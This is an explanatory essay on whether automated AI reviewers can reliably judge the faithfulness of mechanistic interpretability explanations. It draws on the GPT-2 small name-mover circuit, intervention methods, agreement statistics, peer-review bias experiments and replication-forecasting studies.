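# Can automated reviewers reliably judge the plausibility of mechanistic explanations?

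## What an automated reviewer is asked to judge

A mechanistic explanation is a claim about what the internal parts of a neural network compute and how they cause its behaviour. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that produces such claims, human researchers have mostly done the work by forming a hypothesis about part of a model, designing an experiment and revising the hypothesis. This process is slow, and AI systems have begun to take it over. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, that designs its own experiments and writes up what each part of a network does. A second model, GPT-5, then compares the write-ups with explanations that human researchers have published.

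GPT-5 in that arrangement is an automated reviewer, an AI system that judges a mechanistic explanation. The simplest kind is a model grader, a language model that reads a text and returns a score or verdict. More elaborate reviewers run code and experiments. Whether a favourable verdict is informative depends on which question the reviewer answered. "Is this a good explanation?" can be read as several different questions, some of which have little to do with the network.

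### The network and its parts

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Each token position has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which the model's 12 layers read from and add to in turn. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each earlier position, then adds to the current position a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted ones. The numerical output of any of these parts on a given input is called its activation.

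Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. One prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Across more than 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, where a circuit is a set of network components that together carry out a behaviour. By their account, the circuit finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. In the last step, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting both from zero) attends from the final word of the prompt to "Mary" and copies that name to the output. They called this head a "name mover".

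Many explanations concern features instead of heads. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept or pattern. Networks appear to hold more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and a single neuron takes part in many of them. To separate them, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training optimizes only for the rebuilding, so the directions have no names. A person or a model then has to look at the inputs on which a direction is most active and write down what they have in common. Because a production model has millions of features, models now write most of the labels, and people want models to check them.

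### Interventions

Watching activations shows only that a component is active when a behaviour occurs. To find out whether the component contributes to that behaviour, researchers change an internal state and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's average output. Mean ablation replaces the output with that average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which kept the information that a name belongs in that position but not which name it was.

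Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another. For example, if a second sentence has "Anna" where the first has "Mary", a researcher can record the output of head 9.9 on the second sentence and insert it into a run on the first. If head 9.9 copies names, some of the score should move from "Mary" to "Anna". Wang and colleagues used a stricter form, path patching, which holds the other attention heads fixed so that the change reaches the output only by the direct route.

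Wang and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for the name-mover claim. Path patching identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the heads that most directly favoured the right name. These heads placed an average attention weight of 0.59 on that name, and the more they attended to a name, the more strongly they wrote it to the output (a correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also passed names directly through the weights that determine what each head writes. For these three heads, the same name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

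Wang and colleagues then ablated all three heads at once, and the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%. Other heads had made up the difference, including eight that they named "backup name movers" because they move names when the regular heads are removed. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) and *ObserverBench* (2026) both reproduce the effect, but its interpretation is less certain. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reduced an upstream signal gradually instead of deleting it. Of the ten heads in this circuit that their intervention could reach, seven responded in proportion, and all seven were already opposing the signal in the intact model. Removing the signal weakens that opposition and doesn't switch anything on in those seven heads, so "backup" seems to be the wrong word for much of the circuit.

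This refutes the claim that the model cannot do the task without its name movers, but not the claim that head 9.9 copies names. A reviewer who confuses the two will either mistakenly accept the first or mistakenly reject the second.

Interventions are most persuasive when the explanation predicts something odd. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, the model produced "Sacramento". A wrong explanation could easily have failed this test, because the model's output did not depend on how anyone had described the feature.

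### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of explanations that people often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. To cover automated reviewers, the definition of plausibility needs to include machine readers as well as human ones.

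An explanation can easily be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations people wrote and then used to explain another model's decisions. Its explanations will resemble the ones people give, but nothing ensures that they reflect the other model's computation. A current example is the natural language autoencoder, an Anthropic method in which one copy of a model turns an activation into English and another turns the English back into an activation. Both copies are trained to make the reconstructed activation match the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does.

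An explanation can also be accurate but unconvincing, as a printout of every weight in head 9.9 would be. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found a subtler case in text classifiers that work in two stages, where a selector highlights a few words and a predictor decides from those words alone. The highlight counts as faithful because the predictor received nothing else. But the selector could determine the answer itself and signal it through the position of the highlights, or by highlighting commas for one answer and full stops for the other. When Jacovi and Goldberg tried to guess such a system's verdicts on film reviews from the pattern of highlighting, ignoring the words, they were right up to 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. This does not prove that the predictor uses the pattern, but it means that a reader who takes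 the highlighted words as the reason for the verdict may be wrong, even though the highlights accurately record what the predictor received.

They call it dangerous to conflate the two properties, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasoning the model never used, with legal consequences and no reason to suspect a problem. An obviously bad explanation would do less harm. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because the better-looking explanations accompany the right answers, even though every explanation would be false.

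They conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. The same reasoning applies to a model grader that only reads the explanation, but it should not be applied to all judgement. Someone still had to decide that a 95% copying rate supports the name-mover claim, which is a judgement about an experiment rather than about how an explanation sounds.

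*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) compares plausibility and faithfulness across several classifiers. It measures plausibility by agreement with human-marked words and treats the recoverability of a working circuit as a sign of faithfulness. It found no consistent relation between the two. Models from the RoBERTa family scored high on plausibility and often low on circuit recoverability, while several from the BERT family showed the opposite pattern. The study covers only one task, but its results don't support inferring one property from the other.

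Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the network leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask for a graded standard, under which an explanation can be faithful enough for a purpose or on a certain range of inputs. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) confirms from the weights alone that all three name movers, including head 9.9, copy names, but also finds that each implements many other relations. "Name mover" is therefore a poor description of head 9.9 as a whole, even though it describes well what the head does in these sentences.

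There is no agreed way to measure how faithful an explanation is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions vary across tasks and models. The meaning of "faithful" also varies. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model when everything else is ablated, and theirs reached 87% of the model's performance. A cruder circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that write against the right name, came even closer to the model's performance. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful in this sense and still leave out parts of the mechanism.

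### Convincing and probable

In ordinary English, "plausible" has a second meaning, roughly "likely, given what we know". In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (2000) contrasts the likeliest explanation with the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. For example, the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely true but explains almost nothing.

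Lipton also argued that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and this seems partly right. Precision, scope, simplicity and a stated mechanism make an explanation satisfying, and they also tend to appear in well-supported hypotheses. But other features satisfy readers too. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists several from earlier research, including length and an empty label for the phenomenon. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) asked 430 people to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some of them padded with irrelevant remarks about the brain. Participants at every level of expertise preferred the good explanations, but by a surprisingly small margin. The padding raised ratings mostly among those who knew less. So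 how convinced a reader feels depends partly on an explanation's quality and a good deal on its style.

Probability is a different matter, and it can count as evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, set out the relevant quantities for mechanistic explanations. An explanation E has a prior probability given background theory B, written P(E | B), and an accuracy, the probability of the observed data x if E is true. Bayes' rule combines them:

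P(E | x, B) is proportional to P(x | E, B) × P(E | B).

None of this depends on how well E is written. A reviewer who knows the field can contribute to the prior. For instance, researchers had already described induction heads before 2022. These heads detect a repeated sequence and copy the token that followed it last time, so it was not strange to propose a head that copies names.

But priors can mislead too. The circuit that contains head 9.9 also contains induction heads, and Wang and colleagues found that they play a different role there from their usual one. Their output marks the position of the repeated name so that later heads can avoid it. A reviewer relying on precedent would have approved the wrong explanation. Prior probability is useful for deciding which explanations to test, but it is a weak substitute for testing them.

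### What one could ask about head 9.9

Someone with the name-mover claim in hand could put at least five questions to an automated reviewer.

- Does it read well? The answer measures plausibility. A fluent, specific and false account of head 9.9 would pass.
- Does it match published accounts? This tests agreement with Wang and colleagues, and bears on faithfulness only as far as they were right. A model may also have memorised the published circuit, in which case a match may owe nothing to the evidence.
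- Does it predict activations? Here the network can contradict the explanation. If head 9.9 is a name mover, its attention at the last word should fall on the name that occurs once, in sentences nobody has tried yet. That bears on faithfulness, but only in part: an explanation that captures a mere correlate of the head's activity can predict well, and the head's effect on the output goes untested.
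- Does the reported evidence support it? A reviewer can catch bad inferences this way, such as concluding from the 5% drop that the name movers do nothing. The answer bears on faithfulness on condition that the experiments happened as reported and the code did what its authors thought.
- Does it survive a new intervention? This bears on faithfulness most directly, provided the reviewer fixes the prediction before looking at the result. Even so, more than one explanation may survive the same intervention.

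The questions at the top of the list take little work to answer. A model grader can answer the first in seconds without access to GPT-2 small.

### Measuring the reviewer

A reviewer's verdicts are measurements, so their reliability and validity matter. Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same thing agree. Validity is how far a judgement tracks what it is meant to measure, which here is faithfulness. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain that random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. They also list face validity, a minimal kind of validity that a measurement has when its results look plausible. A reviewer of explanations would have face validity if its judgements of plausibility themselves looked plausible.

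A judge can give the same verdict when a claim is reworded and still miss a change in what is claimed. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only the wording. When an edit changed how much was being claimed, so that the verdict should have changed, they changed it 31.9% of the time.

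The usual statistic for agreement between two judges is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each gave verdicts at random, at their usual rates. Suppose two judges each approve 90 of 100 explanations and give the same verdict on 84. By chance they would agree on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures depend on the explanations as well as on the judges. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that some common reliability statistics appear to describe the judge but actually describe the set of items under review.

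Two further measures compare a reviewer's judgments with the truth. Recall is the share of real flaws that the reviewer flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags. Both are necessary because a reviewer that flags everything has perfect recall, even though it also flags every sound item.

Now take 100 explanations, 20 of them flawed, and two judges who both, without knowing it, respond to prose style.

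| Explanations | In truth | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, fluently written | flawed | passes | passes |
| 20, clumsily written | sound | flags | flags |
| 60, fluently written | sound | passes | passes |

The judges agree on all 100 explanations, so kappa between them is 1. Their recall is zero because they flagged none of the 20 flawed explanations, and their false-positive rate is 25% because they flagged 20 of the 80 sound ones. Each judge matches the truth on 60 items, where chance would give 68, so its kappa with the truth is −0.25. Adding a third judge with the same preferences would make the panel look more certain without making it more accurate.

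The "In truth" column exposes them, and filling it in requires ground truth, an answer known independently of any judge. The claim about head 9.9 has no such column because GPT-2 small learned its own way of completing the sentence, and nobody wrote down in advance what the head would do.

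## How far human reviewers agree and what biases them

When there is no ground truth, researchers usually trust an automated reviewer if its verdicts match those of human experts. How much a match shows depends on how consistent the human verdicts are. The best evidence on that consistency comes from peer review, in which specialists advise a journal or conference on whether to publish a manuscript. Social scientists have run experiments on peer review since the 1970s. None of those discussed here used mechanistic explanations as such, but the task is similar because reviewers read an account of research and decide whether to believe it.

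### Agreement on the same manuscript

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Most of the studies reported an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between manuscripts rather than between reviewers. It is 1 when all reviewers give a manuscript the same rating and 0 when one reviewer's rating doesn't help predict another's. The mean was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.40). For results available only as Cohen's kappa, the mean was 0.17 (0.13 to 0.21).

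Agreement varied widely between studies, and Bornmann and his co-authors tested seven possible reasons. Only the number of manuscripts in a study and whether it described the reviewers' rating scale mattered, and together they accounted for about 87% of the variation. Larger studies found less agreement, with an expected coefficient of 0.40 for 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for 500. Bornmann and his co-authors suspect that small studies were published mainly when they found high agreement, and they take a missing description of the scale as a sign of poor quality. They conclude that reports of high agreement are less credible than reports of low agreement. If so, 0.34 is probably too high. A simpler analysis, which gives large studies more weight, produces an average of 0.23.

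Agreement between reviewers did not differ detectably by discipline, although natural scientists might be expected to agree more than social scientists because they share more theory. Hiding the authors' names also made no detectable difference, but this was a weak test because only three of the 44 coefficients in that analysis came from journals known to hide them.

### Two committees for one paper

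At a conference, several reviewers read each paper and discuss it, and a more senior researcher recommends a decision. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how repeatable this whole procedure is.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. As programme chairs in 2014, they randomly divided the reviewers into two committees, and both committees reviewed the same 170 papers, about 10% of the submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report a larger version from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. This time the reviewers did not know that another committee had a copy of the paper.

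| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepts | 43 | 203 |
| Both reject, or the authors withdraw | 101 | 580 |
| Share decided differently | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The kappa for 2021 is about 0.34. The two committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If each had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them, where the 2 is needed because either committee could be the one that accepts. They actually disagreed on 23.0%. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of actual to chance disagreement, here 1 − 0.230/0.351.

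Both figures in that ratio are somewhat uncertain. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. These count as agreement even though neither committee decided on them, and without them kappa is about 0.31. On the other hand, some authors wrote a careful reply only for the copy with the better scores, which may have made the two committees disagree more than they otherwise would have.

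When kappa is in the low 0.30s, a paper's acceptance depends heavily on which committee reviews it. In 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The committees agreed even less on which papers to highlight. One chose 29 for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, barely better than chance.

Beygelzimer and colleagues then asked the senior reviewers why they had disagreed, and got answers on 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondents called the paper borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some splits were about taste, while others arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close prior work that the other had missed.

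### What more reviewers add

An obvious remedy is to ask more people. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result from psychological testing, gives the reliability of the average of n reviewers when each one alone has reliability r:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.34, the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of 1.02/1.68, or about 0.61. With five reviewers it is 0.72, and it takes 18 to reach 0.90. The figure for three is close to what NeurIPS observed in 2021, when the two committees' average scores for a paper, usually based on three or more reviewers each, correlated at 0.58 before discussion and 0.59 after it.

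The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so that one reviewer's excess enthusiasm tends to cancel another's excess severity. Data from 2014 suggest that this assumption can fail. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts: a part common to everyone who reviewed the paper (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper (1.27). After correction for leniency, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion, so the scores of two reviewers of the same paper should correlate at about 0.50.

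Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the 0.55 they found between the two committees. But 0.55 is a correlation between averages, and by the Spearman-Brown formula the averages of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that people on the same committee influenced each other. They read the same authors' reply and discussed the paper, so they came to share opinions that the other committee did not. The model cannot separate those shared opinions from the quality of the paper.

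Errors that everybody shares are worse, because no number of extra reviewers will cancel them.

### Results the reviewer likes

For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short manuscript to 75 people who had reviewed for a leading behaviourist journal. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their later interest in it, as some critics of behaviourism argued. Every referee got the same introduction and methods. For one group, the results favoured the behaviourists. For another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two of the curves so that the results favoured the critics.

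Referees who liked the results rated the methods 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6, while those who didn't rated the same methods 2.4. The average recommendation was 3.2 in the first group, which meant acceptance after moderate revision, and 1.8 in the second, which meant rejection or major revision. A third group, which saw no results, was about as favourable as the first.

A typing error in the manuscript also let Mahoney measure how often referees caught a mistake. The manuscript said that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Among referees who saw unwelcome results, 71% pointed this out, compared with 25% of those who saw welcome results. The difference was statistically significant, even though each group had only a dozen or so referees. It suggests that referees check more carefully when they dislike a conclusion, so a lack of objections may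 not mean that a paper is sound.

The referees expected their recommendations to correlate with other referees' at 0.72, but the actual correlation was 0.30.

Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues later found a similar pattern in medicine, in a randomised trial summarised by the European Association of Science Editors in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). The 210 reviewers each read one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Those who read the positive version were more likely to recommend it, gave its methods higher scores and found fewer errors.

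### Names the reviewer knows

Peters and Ceci (1982) ran the best-known experiment on reputation, which is also one of the hardest to interpret. In *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, they took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious departments, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmission. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws".

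Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original names, so they had no direct test of whether the obscure names caused the rejections. These journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, so choosing at random would have led them to reject about seven of the nine. At NeurIPS, where decisions were better than random, a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Eight out of nine is a higher proportion, so the names may well have played a part, but nine articles are too few to say how large a part.

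Later experiments had proper comparison groups. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, assigned four reviewers to each of 500 papers at a computer-science conference. Two could see who had written the paper and two could not. The blind reviewers' scores served as an estimate of each paper's quality. For papers of equal estimated quality, a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 among reviewers who saw the names. A top university multiplied the odds by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. An increase of 2.10 times in the odds would raise a 30% chance to 47%. Reviewers had volunteered for papers they wanted to read, and those in the group that saw names could also see them when volunteering, so some of the difference may come from how papers were matched to reviewers.

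*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided that problem. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review one paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. In the main comparison, the invitation named neither author, and the manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
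|---|---|---|
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua (early-career) | 65.4% | 9.9% |

The author's name also affected answers to narrower questions, such as whether the data supported the conclusions, which should not depend on who wrote the paper. Reviewers who saw Smith's name gave higher ratings on this question than those who saw no name, and those who saw Inoua's gave slightly lower ones. So breaking a review into specific questions, as many instructions for model graders do, would not have removed the bias here.

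These percentages also show how a bias can increase agreement. Two randomly chosen reviewers from the group that saw no name have a 0.482² + 0.518², or 50%, chance of agreeing on whether to reject the paper. For two who saw Smith's name, the chance is 0.226² + 0.774², or 65%. Someone who measured only agreement would prefer the second pair, even though both pairs read the same paper and the second had no better information about its contents.

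It is less clear how general these effects are. Huber and colleagues used only one paper, and its two authors differed unusually widely in fame. The title of *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* (2021) gives a much more modest finding. A 2025 review, *The present and future of peer review*, says such biases depend heavily on context, and adds that small biases can add up to large disparities when many people make decisions one after another.

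### Irrelevant technical detail

Vocabulary can also sway readers, and the experiments on this come closer to mechanistic explanations. Väth and colleagues' study, which added irrelevant remarks about the brain to explanations, replicated a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues. In both studies, good explanations gave a reason for a psychological finding, while bad ones only restated it.

One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Väth and colleagues reprint the explanations participants read. The good explanation is that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad explanation is that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. The padded versions add that brain scans indicate the curse arises from frontal-lobe circuitry "known to be involved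 in self-knowledge".

Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students but not to the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when it was added.

Bad explanations of neural networks can have the same form. For example, someone might claim that GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" because attention heads in its later layers, known to be involved in predicting names, raise the score of "Mary". The claim mentions real components and may be true, but it adds little to the observation that the model outputs "Mary". A reader who knows a little about transformers could easily mistake it for a mechanism. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* also notes earlier evidence that people prefer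 explanations with more causal factors. Reviewers with this preference would favour a long list of heads over a short one, whether or not the extra heads matter.

Later work has also found the effect. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, summarised by Väth and colleagues, covered 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople. Other studies have shown that the extra length does not fully explain it. Väth and colleagues also report a classroom exercise with 887 science undergraduates, in which the padding instead made the good explanation less convincing. On a scale from −2 to 2, that explanation scored 0.83 without the padding and 0.28 with it, while the bad one stayed near zero either way. But the exercise used only the curse-of-knowledge example, and results varied a lot from year to year.

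Prior opinion biases ordinary readers as well as the referees Mahoney studied. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound and its neuroscience persuasive when the outcome fitted what they already believed, and criticised the identical study when it didn't.

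### When disagreement is useful

Some researchers think low agreement is not a defect. Bornmann and colleagues quote two of them. John Bailar argued that too much agreement means an editor has chosen reviewers who are too alike, making some redundant. Liv Langfeldt argued that a panel may disagree because it represents a wide range of competent views. An editor who picks one generalist and one specialist will get less agreement than an editor who picks two specialists, but may well make a better decision.

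This defence is strongest when reviewers judge importance or originality, because reasonable people weigh the considerations differently. It is weaker for faithfulness. Whether head 9.9 copies names in a certain kind of sentence is a factual question about GPT-2 small, so two reviewers who disagree about the same precise claim cannot both be right.

Even so, differences in expertise remain valuable. If one reviewer notices that an ablation used the wrong baseline and two others miss it, an average or a majority vote would discard the most useful observation. NeurIPS was more sensible with the papers it assigned to two committees. It accepted a paper if either committee wanted to, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. Fatal flaws led it to reject four papers that one committee had accepted. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

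Cortes and Lawrence also argue that inconsistency can be an advantage. Two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and be wrong. If errors are unavoidable, it may be better for them to vary, so that no type of paper is rejected every time. Human reviewers' errors happen to vary in this way. A single model reviewing every explanation in a field would lack this variation, and an explanation wrongly rejected because of one of the model's quirks would have no other reviewer.

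### What a match with human reviewers proves

If a developer reports that an automated reviewer agrees with a human expert about as well as a second human expert does, that may be weak evidence that the automated reviewer can judge faithfulness. Suppose 17% of the variation in human ratings reflects how faithful the explanations are, another 17% reflects a liking for fluent technical prose that all the reviewers share and that is unrelated to faithfulness, and the remaining 66% is personal opinion. Two human reviewers' ratings will then correlate at 0.34, the average that Bornmann and colleagues found.

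A model grader that responded only to the prose would have a correlation of 0.41, the square root of 0.17, with any one human reviewer. It would agree with a human more closely than another human does, because its scores would not contain the noise that personal opinions add. Its correlation with faithfulness would still be zero.

Using a panel of human reviewers as the standard doesn't show whether a grader tracks faithfulness or the reviewers' shared taste in prose. Averaging three reviewers removes much of their personal opinion but none of their shared taste, so the grader's correlation with the human score rises from 0.41 to 0.55. A grader that tracked faithfulness perfectly and ignored the prose would get the same two figures. The even split between faithfulness and taste in this example is invented, and nobody knows the real proportions for mechanistic explanations. Agreement with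 human reviewers cannot reveal them, however many reviewers take part.

Training on human reviews has the same problem. A model trained to predict reviewers' scores learns whatever helps it predict them, including reviewers' responses to famous names, welcome results and impressive vocabulary. Developers can remove the names from the training data, but the vocabulary is harder to remove because a faithful explanation of an attention head also needs technical terms. Separating the influence of wording from that of correctness requires a set of explanations already known to be true or false, in which some of the false ones are written well and some of the true ones badly.

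## Whether expert judgement predicts which findings hold up

Few explanations are already known to be true or false, but what happens to a paper after review can serve as a partial substitute. Some years later, other researchers will have cited or ignored the paper, and a few may have repeated the work. Comparing reviewers' early judgements with these outcomes measures predictive validity, which is how well a judgement forecasts an independent outcome. Unlike agreement between reviewers, predictive validity can reveal a preference they all share, provided the later outcome doesn't depend on the same preference.

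Citations often fail that condition because they measure influence, and people cite papers for being useful, famous or easy to follow as well as for being right. Replication, which tests the same claim on new data, is a closer measure of truth because the new data don't depend on how well anyone wrote up the original. Influence can be a very poor guide to replication. A 2019 conference talk, *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence*, reported that papers that failed replication tests had spread as widely as those that passed.

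### Citations and output

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up what had become of all the submissions, including those that only one committee had reviewed. They compared the reviewers' average score with each paper's impact, measured as log10(1 + citations) to keep a few highly cited papers from dominating. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, most of which had appeared at other venues, the correlation was 0.22, weak but clearly above zero.

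Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. The first part of that conclusion seems generous, because a correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in impact, and one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Some of the contrast may also arise because accepted papers mostly had high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation.

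The reviewers also rated whether the paper might have a major impact and how confident they were in their own review. Among accepted papers, the impact ratings correlated with citations at 0.16. Confidence correlated more strongly than either measure of merit, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which also attract citations. If so, citations are no safer than reviewers' scores as a training target for an automated reviewer.

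Studies of grant scores at the US National Institutes of Health show a similar pattern, although the first ones disagreed. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, and better scores still predicted better results after controlling for applicants' track records and institutions. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the grants with scores in the best 20% and found that the scores were poor at distinguishing the more productive projects.

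Both findings can be right. Li and Agha's data included weaker proposals that were still funded, and panels may well recognise those. But when an agency can fund only about one application in ten, the panel has to choose among strong proposals, and its scores then contain little information. Neither study could show whether the resulting papers were correct.

### Replication as the outcome

The SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, provides a better test. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The typical replication was large enough to have a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The new result was statistically significant and in the original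 direction for 151 claims (55.1%). The rate is 49.3% if each paper is counted once. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

Replication itself is an imperfect test of whether a finding is true. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria of success, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found by simulation that one original study and one replication, at typical sample sizes, often contain too little information to determine whether a finding replicated. So some apparent forecasting error is noise in the replication outcomes, which no forecaster could predict perfectly.

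### How well people forecast

Several replication projects have asked researchers to predict the results. The simplest method is a survey in which each participant estimates the probability that a finding will replicate. In a prediction market, participants instead buy and sell contracts that pay out only if the finding replicates. Those who think a contract is underpriced buy it and push the price up, so the closing price serves as a collective forecast.

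*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings. It counted any forecast of 50% or more as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

| Replication project | Findings | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Surveys | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 62.5% | 58% | 70% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
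| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 54% | 67% | 75% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 51% | 66% | 73% |

Overall, 49% of the findings replicated, so always predicting failure would have been right 51% of the time. Surveys and markets both beat that. But a forecaster who knew only which outcome was more common in each project would have been right 60% of the time. In economics, neither surveys nor markets did better than that forecaster, and in the first psychology project, the surveys did worse.

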